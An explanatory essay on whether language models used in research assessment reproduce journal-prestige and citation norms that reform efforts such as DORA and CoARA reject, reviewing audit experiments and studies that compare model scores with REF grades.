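# Which standards of research quality language models apply when they evaluate science

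## Journal prestige, citation counts and the movement against using them

Research assessment is any judgment of papers, proposals, researchers or departments that affects publication, money or jobs. Experts usually read the work, look at where it appeared and how often other authors cite it, or do both. People now also use language models (systems trained to predict text and then tuned to follow instructions) to help score papers, screen grant applications, compare candidates and choose literature, and some research funders have begun to use them. Since 2012, a reform movement has tried to stop human assessors from judging research by the journal it appeared in. It is not obvious which standard a language model applies when someone asks it to judge research.

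A foundation with 20 fellowships to give might receive 600 applications, each with a short proposal and a list of papers and the journals that published them. If each applicant lists 30 papers, the eight-person panel faces 18,000 of them, so an officer asks a language model to rank the applications and the panel reads only the top 60. An applicant with a paper in *Nature* is ranked 41st. Another, with a similar proposal and a paper in a small specialist journal, is ranked 83rd, so the panel never reads that application. The model may have found a real weakness in the second proposal, or it may have mostly ranked journal names. The panel can't tell which from the ranking alone, and a written justification wouldn't settle it either, because a model can write about originality and method in both cases.

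Panels also relied on prestige long before they had language models. In *Most researchers would receive more recognition if assessed by article-level metrics*, Arabi, Ni and Hutchins (2025) attribute this to limited attention. A single academic job advertisement often draws hundreds of applicants with dozens of relevant papers each, more than any committee can read. Committees therefore use a prestige heuristic, judging work by the standing of its journal, author or institution instead of its content.

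### What the numbers count

A citation count is the number of times other works refer to a paper. The count varies between databases because each covers a different set of journals and books.

The journal impact factor is the number of citations a journal receives in one year to its items from the previous two years, divided by the number of citable items (mainly research articles and reviews) it published in those two years. If a journal published 40 citable items in 2023 and 60 in 2024, and other works cited its items from those years 500 times in 2025, its impact factor for 2025 is 500 / (40 + 60) = 5.0. Eugene Garfield introduced the measure in the 1960s to help librarians decide which journals to buy. Yang recounts this history in *Promotion and tenure for medical physicists*, while arguing against a move to replace the impact factor with article-level measures in promotion decisions.

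An average like this describes a typical paper only if the papers have similar numbers of citations, but citations are very uneven. Here are two invented journals with ten papers each.

| | Citations to each paper in the year | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal A | 62, 14, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Journal B | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 5 |

Journal A has twice the impact factor of Journal B, but eight of A's ten papers fall below its average of 10 citations, and without the most-cited paper that average would drop to about 4. If every paper in A is paired with every paper in B, the B paper has more citations in 54 of the 100 pairs and the A paper in 38, with 8 ties. Even judged by citations alone, a committee that always preferred the paper from Journal A would be wrong more often than right.

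The example is contrived, and a large gap in impact factor between real journals is usually informative, though how informative is disputed. But citations are also unevenly spread within real journals. Fenner (2013), in *What Can Article-Level Metrics Do for You?*, notes that a small percentage of articles accounts for most of a journal's impact factor, and cites an analysis of *Nature*'s impact factor for 2004.

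Arabi and colleagues measured how judging papers by their journal affects researchers. They calculated the median citation rate, adjusted for field and year, of papers in journals with an impact factor above 15, then looked for papers anywhere in the biomedical literature that exceeded that median. Most of these papers were in journals below the cutoff. Among some 50,000 researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 65% would gain more recognition from this citation test and under 5% would gain more from being judged by journal. About half had never published in a journal above the cutoff. This is strong evidence that judging papers by journal misses most highly cited work, but weaker evidence that it misses most good work, because the test itself relies on citation counts.

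In 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, a citation measure for individual researchers. A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. If the ten papers of Journal A all belonged to one person, that person's h-index would be 4, because the fourth paper has 5 citations and the fifth has only 4. The index would still be 4 if the top paper had 6,200 citations instead of 62. It also never falls, even if the researcher stops publishing.

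### What the reformers ask for, and what they leave alone

In December 2012, a group of journal editors and publishers met in San Francisco at the annual meeting of the American Society for Cell Biology and drew up what became DORA's *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment*. The first and most famous of its 18 recommendations is that nobody should use journal-based metrics such as the impact factor as a stand-in for the quality of an individual article, to assess a scientist's contributions, or in decisions on hiring, promotion or funding. Two others are that funders and institutions should tell applicants that the content of a paper matters much more than publication metrics "or the identity of the journal in which it was published". The reference to the journal's identity is important for language models because a model that has read enough about science hardly needs an impact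 factor to recognize a prestigious journal. The files in the fellowship case contain journal names but no impact factors.

DORA encourages publishers to offer a range of article-level metrics and researchers to use them in their own statements as evidence of a paper's impact, so it is not a ban on metrics. A panel member can point out that a paper has 300 citations in a field where 30 is normal without breaking any of its rules. The declaration also makes no recommendation about the fame of an author or a university.

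*The Leiden Manifesto for research metrics* (Hicks et al., 2015), published in *Nature* by five specialists in the measurement of science, sets out ten principles. The first is that numbers should support expert judgment and never replace it, although indicators can help by exposing bias in peer review. Most of the other principles concern misuse. Raw comparisons across fields are meaningless because top mathematics journals have impact factors of around 3 and top cell biology journals of around 30. A researcher's h-index rises with age and depends on the database, with some computer scientists scoring about 10 in the Web of Science and 20 to 30 in Google Scholar. Hicks et al. consider reading a researcher's work much more appropriate than relying on one number.

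Hicks and Wouters make two points that bear directly on language models. The first is about incentives. In the 1990s Australia funded universities partly by the number of papers they produced, and by 2000 a paper in a refereed journal was worth about 800 Australian dollars to its university. Output went up, but in less-cited journals. The second is that the people being assessed should be able to check the data and the analysis, and that no one should accept "a black-box evaluation machine". Hicks and Wouters had commercial vendors of citation data in mind, but the description also fits a language model fairly well.

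The most recent of the three texts is the Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment of July 2022, which the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) oversees. CoARA describes the agreement's vision as assessment based on qualitative judgment, for which peer review is essential, supported by "the responsible use of quantitative indicators". Signatories make ten commitments. In the list that COST, a European body for research networks, reproduced when it signed, the second is to base assessment primarily on qualitative evaluation, the third is to abandon inappropriate uses of journal- and publication-based metrics, particularly the impact factor and the h-index, and the fourth is to avoid rankings of research organisations.

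CoARA's *The Commitments* calls it "inappropriate" to rely exclusively on counts of an author's papers, patents, citations or grants, or to assess a piece of work by metrics relating to its venue, format or language. Citations may therefore be considered alongside other evidence, but venue metrics may not be used at all. The notes also allow organisations to explore new tools and processes for assessing quality alongside peer review, and a language model could be one such tool.

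The three texts do not give the officer in the fellowship case one clear rule. A model that moves an applicant up for the word *Nature* does what DORA and CoARA set out to end. If it moves an applicant up for a highly cited paper, it probably does nothing wrong under any of the three texts, as long as it also weighs other things. None of them clearly covers a preference for the applicant from a famous university. The commitment on rankings comes closest, because CoARA does not want the criteria behind university league tables to be applied to individuals, but a university's reputation is not the same as its league position. All three texts also date from before the wide use of chat-based language models, and assume a human assessor who can be told the rules. DORA's *Implementing Responsible Research Assessment at RFOs* (2026), a guide for research funders, still makes that assumption. It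 advises funders to name the metrics that reviewers should not use, such as journal prestige and the h-index. With a model, that advice would naturally go in the prompt, but whether it has any effect there needs to be tested.

### What committees do

In *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure*, McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues (2019) searched 864 documents on promotion from 129 universities in the United States and Canada for the impact factor and close synonyms. They found such terms at 23% of the universities. The share was 40% at research-intensive universities, 18% at those that mainly award master's degrees, and zero at the 33 undergraduate colleges. Of the 30 universities with a mention, 26 had at least one that was supportive of the metric's use, and 4 had one that was cautionary. No document prohibited its use. At 19 of the 30, a document associated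 the impact factor with quality.

Some of the rules are mechanical formulas. One institute at Loyola University Chicago multiplied an article's citations by its journal's impact factor. An article with 20 citations would earn 200 points in a journal with an impact factor of 10, but 40 points in a journal with an impact factor of 2, for the same influence on the same field. In *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes*, Schimanski and Alperin (2018) quote a department that multiplied each member's number of papers, adjusted for co-authors, by the journals' impact factors, and based promotions and hiring partly on the result.

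The 23% is lower than the volume of complaints would suggest, as McKiernan and colleagues acknowledge, but they think it underestimates use. They didn't count vaguer phrases such as "top-tier journal", which a committee member may well take to mean a high impact factor, and documents don't show what people say in private. None of the universities in the sample had signed DORA, so the study couldn't test whether signing changes anything.

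A newer study, *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025), covers far more of the world. It analysed 532 policies for promotion to full professor, from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. Weighted by the number of researchers in each country, 92% of the policies used some quantitative measure of research output and 77% some qualitative one. About 62% used publication counts, 43% used journal indexing in particular databases, and 27% used citations. Only 28% mentioned publication quality in a sense that did not rest on metrics. The 43% does not establish a rise from the earlier 23%, because journal indexing need not mean an impact factor and the samples have little in common. Lim and colleagues gathered the policies through personal networks and recorded only whether a criterion was present, not how committees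 applied it.

*A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility* (Hrynaszkiewicz, Novich and colleagues, 2026) asked 485 biologists who had recently served on grant or hiring committees how they judge whether research is credible. Of these, 48% said they usually consider the journal's reputation, and 19% the impact factor. Counting author or laboratory reputation as well, 57% used at least one such outside signal. Only 1 to 2% used outside signals alone; most also looked at the methods, the figures and the work itself. The survey dates from 2022, and most responses came through the mailing lists of PLOS, the open-access publisher that employs the authors, so the results don't represent biologists at large. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to admit using the impact factor. Still, it seems realistic that assessors read the work and also consider the journal's name, and this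 is the human baseline for comparing models.

### How a language model reaches a verdict

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, they adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word) in a very large body of text. That text is likely to include research papers with their reference lists, academic CVs, and university news pages celebrating a paper in *Science*, as well as DORA and many angry essays about the impact factor. In the second stage, developers tune the model on examples of good answers and on people's or other models' ratings of competing answers, which makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Neither stage needs to contain a definition of good research. When a user asks for a mark from 1 to 10, the model produces it as it produces any other word, as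 a likely continuation of the text in front of it, including any journal names the user left in. The same request can yield a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next, so careful users average several runs.

A model can evaluate research by scoring one text against a set of criteria, as a referee does. It can also compare candidates, which forces a choice where scores might tie. The result can depend on which file comes first in the prompt, so a fair test has to swap the order. Or the model can choose from a list, as when a scientist asks for the ten most relevant papers on a topic. This is the hardest kind to recognize as assessment, because the papers left out get no score or explanation, and their authors never learn that the model considered them.

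When asked whether the impact factor is a good measure of a paper's quality, a current model will very probably answer no, and may cite DORA. This shows an absorbed norm, which is a standard the model has learned and can state or reveal under probing. It doesn't show an applied norm, which is a standard that changes the model's verdict in an evaluation. The same model might cite DORA and still rank the author with a *Nature* paper first. Conversely, a model may be able to rank fifty journals by prestige from memory, yet give a paper the same score whichever of them is named at the top of the page. Models' answers about metrics are therefore limited evidence of how they use metrics in evaluations.

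The direct way to find out which standards a model applies is an audit experiment, in which the researcher holds the work fixed, varies one label and measures the change in the verdict. For example, a model could score 200 abstracts with the name of a famous university on each, then the same 200 with the name of an obscure one. If the average score is 7.4 in the first case and 7.1 in the second, and there are enough runs to rule out chance, the label caused the difference. If most applications score between 7 and 7.5, a gap of 0.3 can determine whether a good number of them are read or thrown out. A third version with no university would show whether the famous name raised the score or the obscure one lowered it.

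An audit measures only the effect of the label it varies. It does not show whether the rest of the model's judgment is sound, and it can miss other signs of prestige, such as expensive equipment in the methods section. Blinding, which means removing author, affiliation, journal and citation information before evaluation, is also imperfect, because a model may recognise a well-known paper from its training data even without the names.

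Testing a model's judgment requires comparing it with someone else's, usually by rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items. If experts rank five papers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, four of the papers are out by one place, so Σd² = 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give -1, and unrelated orders give values near 0. Real correlations tend to be lower than the one in this example. In the survey of biologists, the importance that people gave to "credible" research correlated at 0.57 with the importance they gave to "trustworthy or reliable" research, and at only 0.13 with the importance they gave to "impactful" research.

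The expert ranking often comes from the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic national exercise in which expert panels grade universities' research outputs on a scale of up to four stars. The grades influence public funding, so they carry more weight than a referee's opinion. They also give researchers a large set of expert judgements to compare with a model's.

A high correlation with panels' grades is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the model reached its scores. If the papers that panels admire tend to appear in prestigious journals, a model that used only the journal names would also agree with the panels to some degree. To find out whether a model is judging the text, researchers have to remove the journal names, or swap them while keeping the papers the same.

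## The case that models inherit prestige norms and will spread them

Suppose the foundation in the fellowship case has signed DORA, no longer asks applicants for impact factors, and tells its reviewers to ignore journal names. Then its officer gives the 600 applications to a language model that learned from decades of text in which people treated a paper in *Nature* as proof of quality. The worry is that the model will bring back the old standard without anyone deciding to. Different authors have made different parts of this argument, which has five premises in all.

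1. Scientific writing treats famous journals and high citation counts as marks of quality. Citation measures are "sometimes even regarded as gold standards for research quality", write Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*.
2. Models learn that association. They "encode latent associations from training corpora", according to Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*.
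3. Models apply the association when someone asks them to judge. A model that scores a candidate from MIT above an identical one from the University of Guayaquil "reproduces existing hierarchies of institutional prestige", Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache write.
4. One model serves many institutions, so its habits spread. Wilder, in *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, calls this "algorithmic monoculture" and fears that researchers will end up "optimizing to meet the taste of a few LLMs".
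5. Reform came later than most of the text that models learn from, so models mostly learn the older standard. Reformers therefore can't count on models to update it for them. Gadd and Jennings (2025), in *Is there a place for AI in research assessment?*, warn against relying on AI to "rethink what 'quality' looks like".

If all five are true, models will apply a standard that many institutions have formally given up, and apply it more uniformly than human committees did.

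The premise about scientific writing is the safest. Thelwall and Yang cite a survey in which 16% of researchers said metrics entirely determined how others assessed their work, and another 39% said metrics mostly did. People who rely on metrics also write references, news items and CVs that reflect those metrics, and this text may end up in a model's training data.

Some arithmetic illustrates the premise about spread. Suppose an applicant has published only in little-known journals and applies to five funders, with a 20% chance at each. If the five panels decide independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five use the same model and it gives the same answer every time, the chance stays at 20%. Wilder likes the randomness of human review for much the same reason, because it gives unusual ideas some chance of getting through, and argues that more capable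 models don't solve the problem. But Wilder is worried about uniform taste in general rather than prestige, and even expects less famous authors to benefit from a variety of recommendation systems, each trained on the preferences of a different researcher or group.

Models also differ in strictness. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models were asked whether published articles contained clear errors. For one humanities journal, two of the models answered yes in 58% of their usable answers, while the third answered yes for almost every article. Two funders using different models might therefore get different results. That is only partly reassuring, because models that differ in strictness can still favor the same journals. All four models that Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache tested gave higher scores to candidates with a paper in *Nature*.

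It is also unclear how far the spread has gone. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) covers about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and finds that models' effect on science as a whole is still limited. That evidence is about papers, though, and models could be changing assessment faster than they change writing. The Research on Research Institute's *Can national research assessment systems survive the AI storm?* points out that reviewers have reason to hide their use of AI, because admitting it could expose an assessment exercise to litigation.

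DORA dates from 2012 and the CoARA agreement from 2022, but much of the text on the web is newer than DORA, which weakens the premise about timing. Developers rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders can't easily check the proportions. The premise is stronger if it is about volume. For every essay against the impact factor there are probably thousands of CVs, press releases and departmental news pages that celebrate papers in famous journals, and people kept writing these after 2012.

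### Training text and human raters

Models most obviously pick up the standard through word associations. A model trained on many news items in which "published in *Science*" appears close to "breakthrough" will tend to predict praise after the journal's name. Research methods can carry similar associations. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, gives the example of an abstract that mentions a randomised controlled trial. The model may connect the phrase with the praise and high scores that such trials receive in health research, and give the paper a higher score.

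Some evidence suggests that models contain associations of this kind. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) reports a study using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Four types of feature were associated with higher quality: descriptions of rigorous methods, signs that a paper is a survey or literature review, references to fast-moving fields and technologies, and the jargon of particular research communities. An assessor should look for rigour, but reviews and papers on fashionable topics also tend to attract citations. A model that links them with quality may therefore have learned part of what the citation system rewards, without relying on journal names.

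The evidence on universities is more direct. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache cite earlier work in which 72% of the universities that models suggested were top-ranked, although such universities enrol under 9% of real students. When a model wrote synthetic CVs for *Prestige over merit* (2025), it exaggerated the real link between prestigious institutions and successful careers. These results show that models have learned associations with prestige. The associations very plausibly come from the training text, but that is an inference. Demonstrating it would require training two models on data that differed only in how much of it contained these associations, and none of these studies did that.

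Developers could also introduce the standard during tuning. A rater comparing two assessments of a paper might prefer the one that mentions its prestigious journal because it sounds better informed, and thousands of such choices would train the model to favor such assessments. There seems to be no direct evidence that this happens. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache provide some indirect evidence about which preferences remain after tuning. They had four models score candidates with identical credentials but different names and universities on a ten-point scale. Candidates from MIT scored 0.30 points higher than those from the University of Guayaquil. The largest gap between English, Latino and Arabic names was 0.09 points, which was not statistically significant, and the English names scored lowest.

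They conclude that tuning has removed measurable discrimination by name but not by institution. That would make sense, since developers have worked hard to reduce ethnic bias and have had little reason to address bias based on a university's reputation. However, they didn't test the untuned models, so they can't show that there was a name bias to remove.

A developer or university could also tune a model on experts' quality scores to match them more closely. Gadd and Jennings question this goal because the experts' scores may not be correct. If the experts favoured well-known journals, a closer match would reproduce more of that preference.

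### What models remember about papers and journals

A model might also favour a paper because it has memorised where the paper appeared, even if someone has removed the journal's name. To test this, Thelwall gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked it to guess, without web search, each article's journal, year, first author's affiliation and number of citations. The prompt used the word "guess" because the model often left fields blank when asked to "report" the facts. Six other models did the same for two smaller sets: the most-cited articles of the year and articles with no citations.

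| Model | Correct journal, uncited articles | Correct journal, most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o-mini | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 6.4% | 56.8% |
| Five open-weight models | 1.2–2.7% | 23.8–39.6% |

ChatGPT 4o-mini guessed the publication year correctly for 29.8% of the uncited articles and 48.4% of the most-cited ones, and it guessed the journal correctly less often. Even for the most-cited articles, its guess at the affiliation matched any author's only 13.6% of the time, and its citation estimates had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the real counts. Within single journals, that correlation was close to zero.

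The model most often guessed the more prestigious *Physical Review Letters* for articles in *Physical Review B*, and the more prestigious *Advanced Materials* for articles in *ACS Applied Materials and Interfaces*. For 1,845 *Physical Review B* articles, it placed the first author at the University of California, Berkeley, and it was right about 26 of them. It was probably falling back on names that appear often in similar text rather than favoring prestigious ones, since it also placed thousands of authors at a non-existent "University of XYZ" and often guessed *Renewable Energy* for articles in *Energies*.

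An earlier test supports the same conclusion. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to evaluate 217 retracted or otherwise problematic studies 30 times each. All the studies had attracted a lot of attention online, but none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problems. If a model doesn't connect a paper with its widely discussed retraction, it is unlikely to connect an ordinary paper with its journal's reputation.

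Thelwall concludes that smaller models without web search will rarely rely on remembered citations or journal reputation when they score an article. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, use the same result to limit the argument that models inherit prestige norms. They accept that models may pick up reputational cues when assessing something like a whole department, but consider this less likely for single articles.

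This is convincing for most papers, but less so for famous ones. ChatGPT 4.1 named the right journal for more than half of the most-cited articles, and Thelwall expects larger models to do better. Today's best models are far more capable than any of the seven tested. If models score a paper higher because they remember it is famous, the benefit will go mainly to papers that are already well known, a pattern sociologists of science call the Matthew effect.

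The test also measures only the link between a paper and its journal, not what a model has learned about the journals themselves. In the fellowship case, the model only needs to have learned that *Nature* is prestigious. It doesn't need to remember where anything appeared, because the applicant's file already names the journal.

A search tool can also supply the missing facts. When Thelwall asked ChatGPT 5, with web search, about one of the articles in *Energies*, it correctly gave the journal, publication date, first author's university and citation count (about 26). An officer who blinds 600 applications but leaves web search on may not have blinded them at all. Thelwall's example shows that this information can reach the model, but not that it changes a score.

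### The evaluator's own instructions

An institution that uses a model can also write the standard into the prompt. Langfeldt and colleagues gave their models a slightly reworded version of the REF's instructions for assessors, which cover originality, significance and rigour. A university could as easily paste in a rule like the one at Loyola University Chicago, which multiplied an article's citations by its journal's impact factor. The model would then be following the university's standard, which the university could remove by editing the prompt.

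Thelwall (2026) argues in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation* that this flexibility is an advantage of models over citation counts, because an evaluator can adapt the prompt to the purpose of the evaluation. But good instructions may not cancel what the model learned earlier. A prompt to assess only rigour still leaves open what counts as a sign of rigour, and the model could treat publication in a famous journal as one. Thelwall thinks it is reasonable to expect that models have learned biases from their training text, but says nobody knows how large these biases are or what form they take.

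### How models answer when asked about research quality

No published study seems to have asked language models directly whether assessors should use the impact factor, so it is a guess that they would advise against it.

The closest work is *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025). A model acting as a peer reviewer first proposed criteria for telling better papers from worse ones. These matched the conventional ideals of science, which the model overstated even more than human reviewers do. It then revised its criteria after seeing pairs of papers that human reviewers had rated differently. The revised criteria focused more on how accessible a paper was and how well it told its story, and the model was more confident and consistent when it used them.

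This is good evidence that a model's first answer about quality is a poor guide to what separates high-rated papers from low-rated ones. It is weaker evidence about what models do by default, because the model changed its criteria only after seeing human ratings. It also concerns storytelling, not journal prestige. Still, if a model can recite the official ideals of peer review while other criteria determine the ratings, it could easily do the same with the ideals in DORA.

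### CoARA's working group on AI

Assessment reformers have started to respond. CoARA's working group on ethics and research integrity in assessment involving data and AI (ERIP) launched in March 2024 to develop guidance and tools. In CoARA's *A whitepaper on reforming research assessment* (2025), the group's members call for a move away from "outdated, publication-centric evaluation" and propose software that institutions and funders could use to set up assessment procedures that match their own values. Such software would help keep prestige out of the written criteria, but a model could still favor prestige because of what it learned in training.

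In October 2025, the group published an essay by Van den Hooff and Coler (2025), *Ethical Implications of AI Integration in Research Assessment*, which considers how AI tools affect research culture, equity and scientific values, and makes practical recommendations for responsible evaluation. The group's landscape analysis, CoARA's *Responsible AI in Research Assessment* (2025), was published the same day and includes fairness and transparency among its four central values. An inherited preference for famous journals would conflict with both, since it would disadvantage some applicants for reasons they could not see or challenge.

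Coler returned to the essay in a talk on June 12, 2026. *Ethical Implications of AI in Research Assessment* (Coler, 2026) describes three things that had changed by then. There was new evidence on model-assisted peer review from AAAI and NeurIPS, two large AI conferences. Institutions had to work out what the European Union's AI Act would require of them, and Coler gave the deadline for high-risk systems as August 2, 2026. ERIP was building infrastructure in response. Of these changes, the new evidence probably matters most to the inheritance argument, which so far rests more on plausible mechanisms than on measurements.

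### Which premises experiments can test

Audit experiments are the most direct test of whether models apply the association when they judge research. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) reports that so far there are suggestions, but no proof, that models are biased when they score research quality. Experiments can also show whether models have learned the association, but they rarely reveal whether it came from training text, raters or something else.

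Experiments can test only part of the premise about spread. Running the same audit on many models would show whether they share a preference, but finding out how many institutions rely on the same model would require surveys or disclosure. Researchers could test the premise about timing without access to training data by repeating one audit on successive models and checking whether the effect of a journal's name shrinks as newer text is added to the training data. Testing the premise about scientific writing would require surveys and text analysis.

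The argument depends most on the premise that models apply what they have learned when they evaluate papers. If a journal's name doesn't change a model's evaluation, it hardly matters how well the model has learned the journal's reputation.

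## The case that models can judge papers by reading them

A model can't easily favor famous journals if it isn't told where a paper appeared. Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, has tested a method in which a model sees only an article's title and abstract and grades the article by the criteria that REF panels use. His memory tests suggest that smaller models can seldom identify where an ordinary paper appeared, so their scores are unlikely to depend on the journal. Yet in most fields their averaged scores agree with expert judgment better than citation counts do. The models must then be responding to the words of the title and abstract, and the worry about inherited prestige looks overstated, at least for single papers.

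### From an abstract to a score

Thelwall (2025), in *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*, applied the method to 107,212 journal articles that UK universities had submitted to the 2021 REF. Each request contained a lightly edited copy of the REF's guidance for its assessors, followed by the words "Score this article:", the title and the abstract. The guidance defines originality as an important and innovative contribution, rigour as coherent argument and sound methods, and significance as the influence that the work has had, or could have, on scholarship, policy or practice. Citations measure something close to the influence a paper has already had, so even these criteria leave some room for the older standard. The guidance also defines the four grades, from one star for nationally recognised work to four for world-leading work.

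The model produced a written assessment that nearly always included a star score, which a program extracted. Thelwall submitted each article five times and averaged the scores.

Averaging repeated scores helps distinguish between articles. Models tend to give almost everything a 3 or a 4, so one score hardly separates two articles. But an article scored 3, 3, 3, 4 and 3 averages 3.2, while one scored 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4 averages 3.8. Thelwall (2024), in *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models*, cites an earlier test in which single scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with human scores, while the average of 15 scores had a correlation of 0.51.

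A standard formula shows how this can happen. If each run adds random error to a stable tendency, the average of *n* runs correlates with the experts at r√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)), where *r* is the correlation for one run and *ρ* is the correlation between runs. With r = 0.20 and ρ = 0.1, fifteen runs give 0.50, close to what Thelwall observed. However, averaging removes only random error, so if a model favours a fashionable topic on every run, the average will contain the same bias.

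The next step is to compare the averages with expert grades. The REF destroyed its scores for individual articles to keep them private, and published only the share of each department's work at each grade. Thelwall had access to the scores for an earlier project and calculated each department's average for journal articles before they were deleted. Every article therefore gets its department's average as a stand-in for its own grade. If one department averaged 3.3 and another 3.0, every article from the first, including any the panel thought poor, counts as better than every article from the second.

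Thelwall tested citations in the same way. He replaced each citation count *c* with ln(1 + *c*) to keep a few hugely cited papers from dominating the result. Because citations vary by field and age, he then divided this figure by its average for articles from the same field and year. An article with 19 citations has ln(20), or about 3.0. If the average for its field and year is 1.5, it scores 2.0.

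### Results in 34 fields

| | Correlation with departmental REF grades, all articles | Fields where ChatGPT 4o agreed better with the grades |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o, average of five runs | 0.420 | |
| Citations counted in early 2021 | 0.223 | 26 of 34 |
| Citations counted in December 2024 | 0.227 | 21 of 34 |

ChatGPT 4o's scores correlated positively with the grades in every field except Classics, and the correlation was statistically significant in 31 fields. The smaller ChatGPT 4o-mini did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.416. Citations did clearly better than the model only in physics and clearly worse in nine fields. Nearly four extra years of citations barely helped, even though citations should do worst on recent papers.

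The counts of fields are better evidence than the overall correlation of 0.420. That figure pools all the articles, so it also rises if panels in some fields gave higher grades and the model scores those fields' abstracts higher too. Correlations within fields can be much lower, such as about 0.2 in Thelwall's own area, which the REF groups with communication and media studies. But departmental averages hide most of the differences between articles, which lowers every correlation, so the true agreement within fields is probably stronger than it looks.

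Thelwall tried to correct for this. Before the deletion, it was possible to calculate how well the experts' own article scores correlated with the departmental averages, which gives a ceiling for any indicator that judges articles alone. In one field the model's correlation was above that ceiling, so there at least the model was picking up something about departments. Thelwall suggests that some strong departments may specialise in topics that ChatGPT scores highly regardless of each article's quality.

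The departmental grades are also public, so the model could have learned them in training. To connect them to articles, it would have had to combine a file that links articles to departments with a separate website that gives the departments' results. The assessments that Thelwall read discussed only the content of the articles and never mentioned a journal, author or university. Private scores are still a better test because the model can't have learned them in training.

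### Private scores and expert recommendations

The best-known private test produced the highest correlation. Thelwall had ChatGPT 4o score 51 information science papers, some of them rejected or never submitted, 30 times each. The correlation with human scores was 0.67. But Thelwall had written all 51 papers and supplied the human scores, so the result shows that the model can roughly reproduce one researcher's view of their own work. It is not good evidence that the model would match a panel's scores as closely.

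Two details of this test cast some doubt on the idea that the model judges papers by reading them. Titles and abstracts gave better results than the full text. An older model, ChatGPT 3.5-turbo, still achieved a correlation of 0.46 when given only titles, which contain almost no information about rigour. A person who graded papers this well from titles alone would be making good guesses from the topic and phrasing. Thelwall similarly describes the scores as guesses at quality based on the information in the abstract.

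Langfeldt and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with other people's judgments. They used 58 articles from Sheffield's Information School, each with a private rating from the school's internal review, and removed journal and author details from the full texts. Three models' scores had moderate positive correlations with the ratings, whichever version of the article they received. The sample was too small to establish which model or input was best, but the study makes leaked REF grades a less likely explanation for the earlier results.

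The models' written assessments also differed from the experts'. Human reviewers raised specific problems, while the models made general remarks about sample sizes and generalisability, and sometimes criticised an abstract for omitting details that were in the full paper. The models tended not to give low marks. One reviewer thought a study would be useful only in the place where it was done, but the models praised its international excellence. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that a model largely accepts a paper's claims about its own importance, whereas an expert knows what the field considers interesting.

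A larger study, *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to holding the journal fixed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues used H1 Connect, a service on which biomedical researchers recommend papers to colleagues. They collected 4,994 articles with at least three recommendations and 4,538 with none, taken from the same journal issues, and tested whether models could tell the two groups apart. Journal prestige would help the models little, because the recommended and unrecommended papers mostly come from the same journals.

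Without examples or extra training, the models were right between 54% and 68.5% of the time, and GPT-5 was the most accurate. Always answering "recommended" would have been right about 53% of the time. Most models recommended too many papers. Further training on examples labelled with the experts' verdicts, known as fine-tuning, raised ChatGPT 4o-mini's accuracy from 65% to 84%. Predicting whether an expert had rated a paper good, very good or exceptional was much harder. The best fine-tuned model was right 46% of the time, against 33% for guessing.

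An untrained model can detect only some of what experts value when differences between journals are mostly controlled for. The 84% is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues took no unrecommended papers from *Nature*, *Science* and five other broad journals. If recommended papers from those journals stayed in the pool, a fine-tuned model could have gained accuracy by learning to recognize the journals' abstracts. Fine-tuning also brought the model's verdicts closer to citation counts, with a correlation of about 0.58, while most untrained models stayed below 0.4. The experts' own recommendations had the strongest link with citations, so training a model to agree with experts also taught it to agree with citations, as Gadd and Jennings's doubts about copying expert scores would suggest.

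### Journal quality factors

Thelwall's scores can also be used to rank journals. In *Journal Quality Factors from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kousha (2025) define a journal quality factor as the average quality score ChatGPT gives a journal's articles from a given year. It resembles an impact factor, but uses model scores instead of citations. If a journal's 100 sampled articles averaged 3.1 stars, its journal quality factor would be 3.1.

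Researchers calculated the journal quality factor for 1,300 journals, using 100 articles from each, and compared the results with official journal rankings from Poland, Finland and Norway. The typical correlation across 25 fields was 0.641, and it was positive in 24 of them. In most fields, average citation rates correlated about as strongly with the rankings. The main exception was mathematics, where the correlation was 0.824 for the journal quality factor and zero for citation rates.

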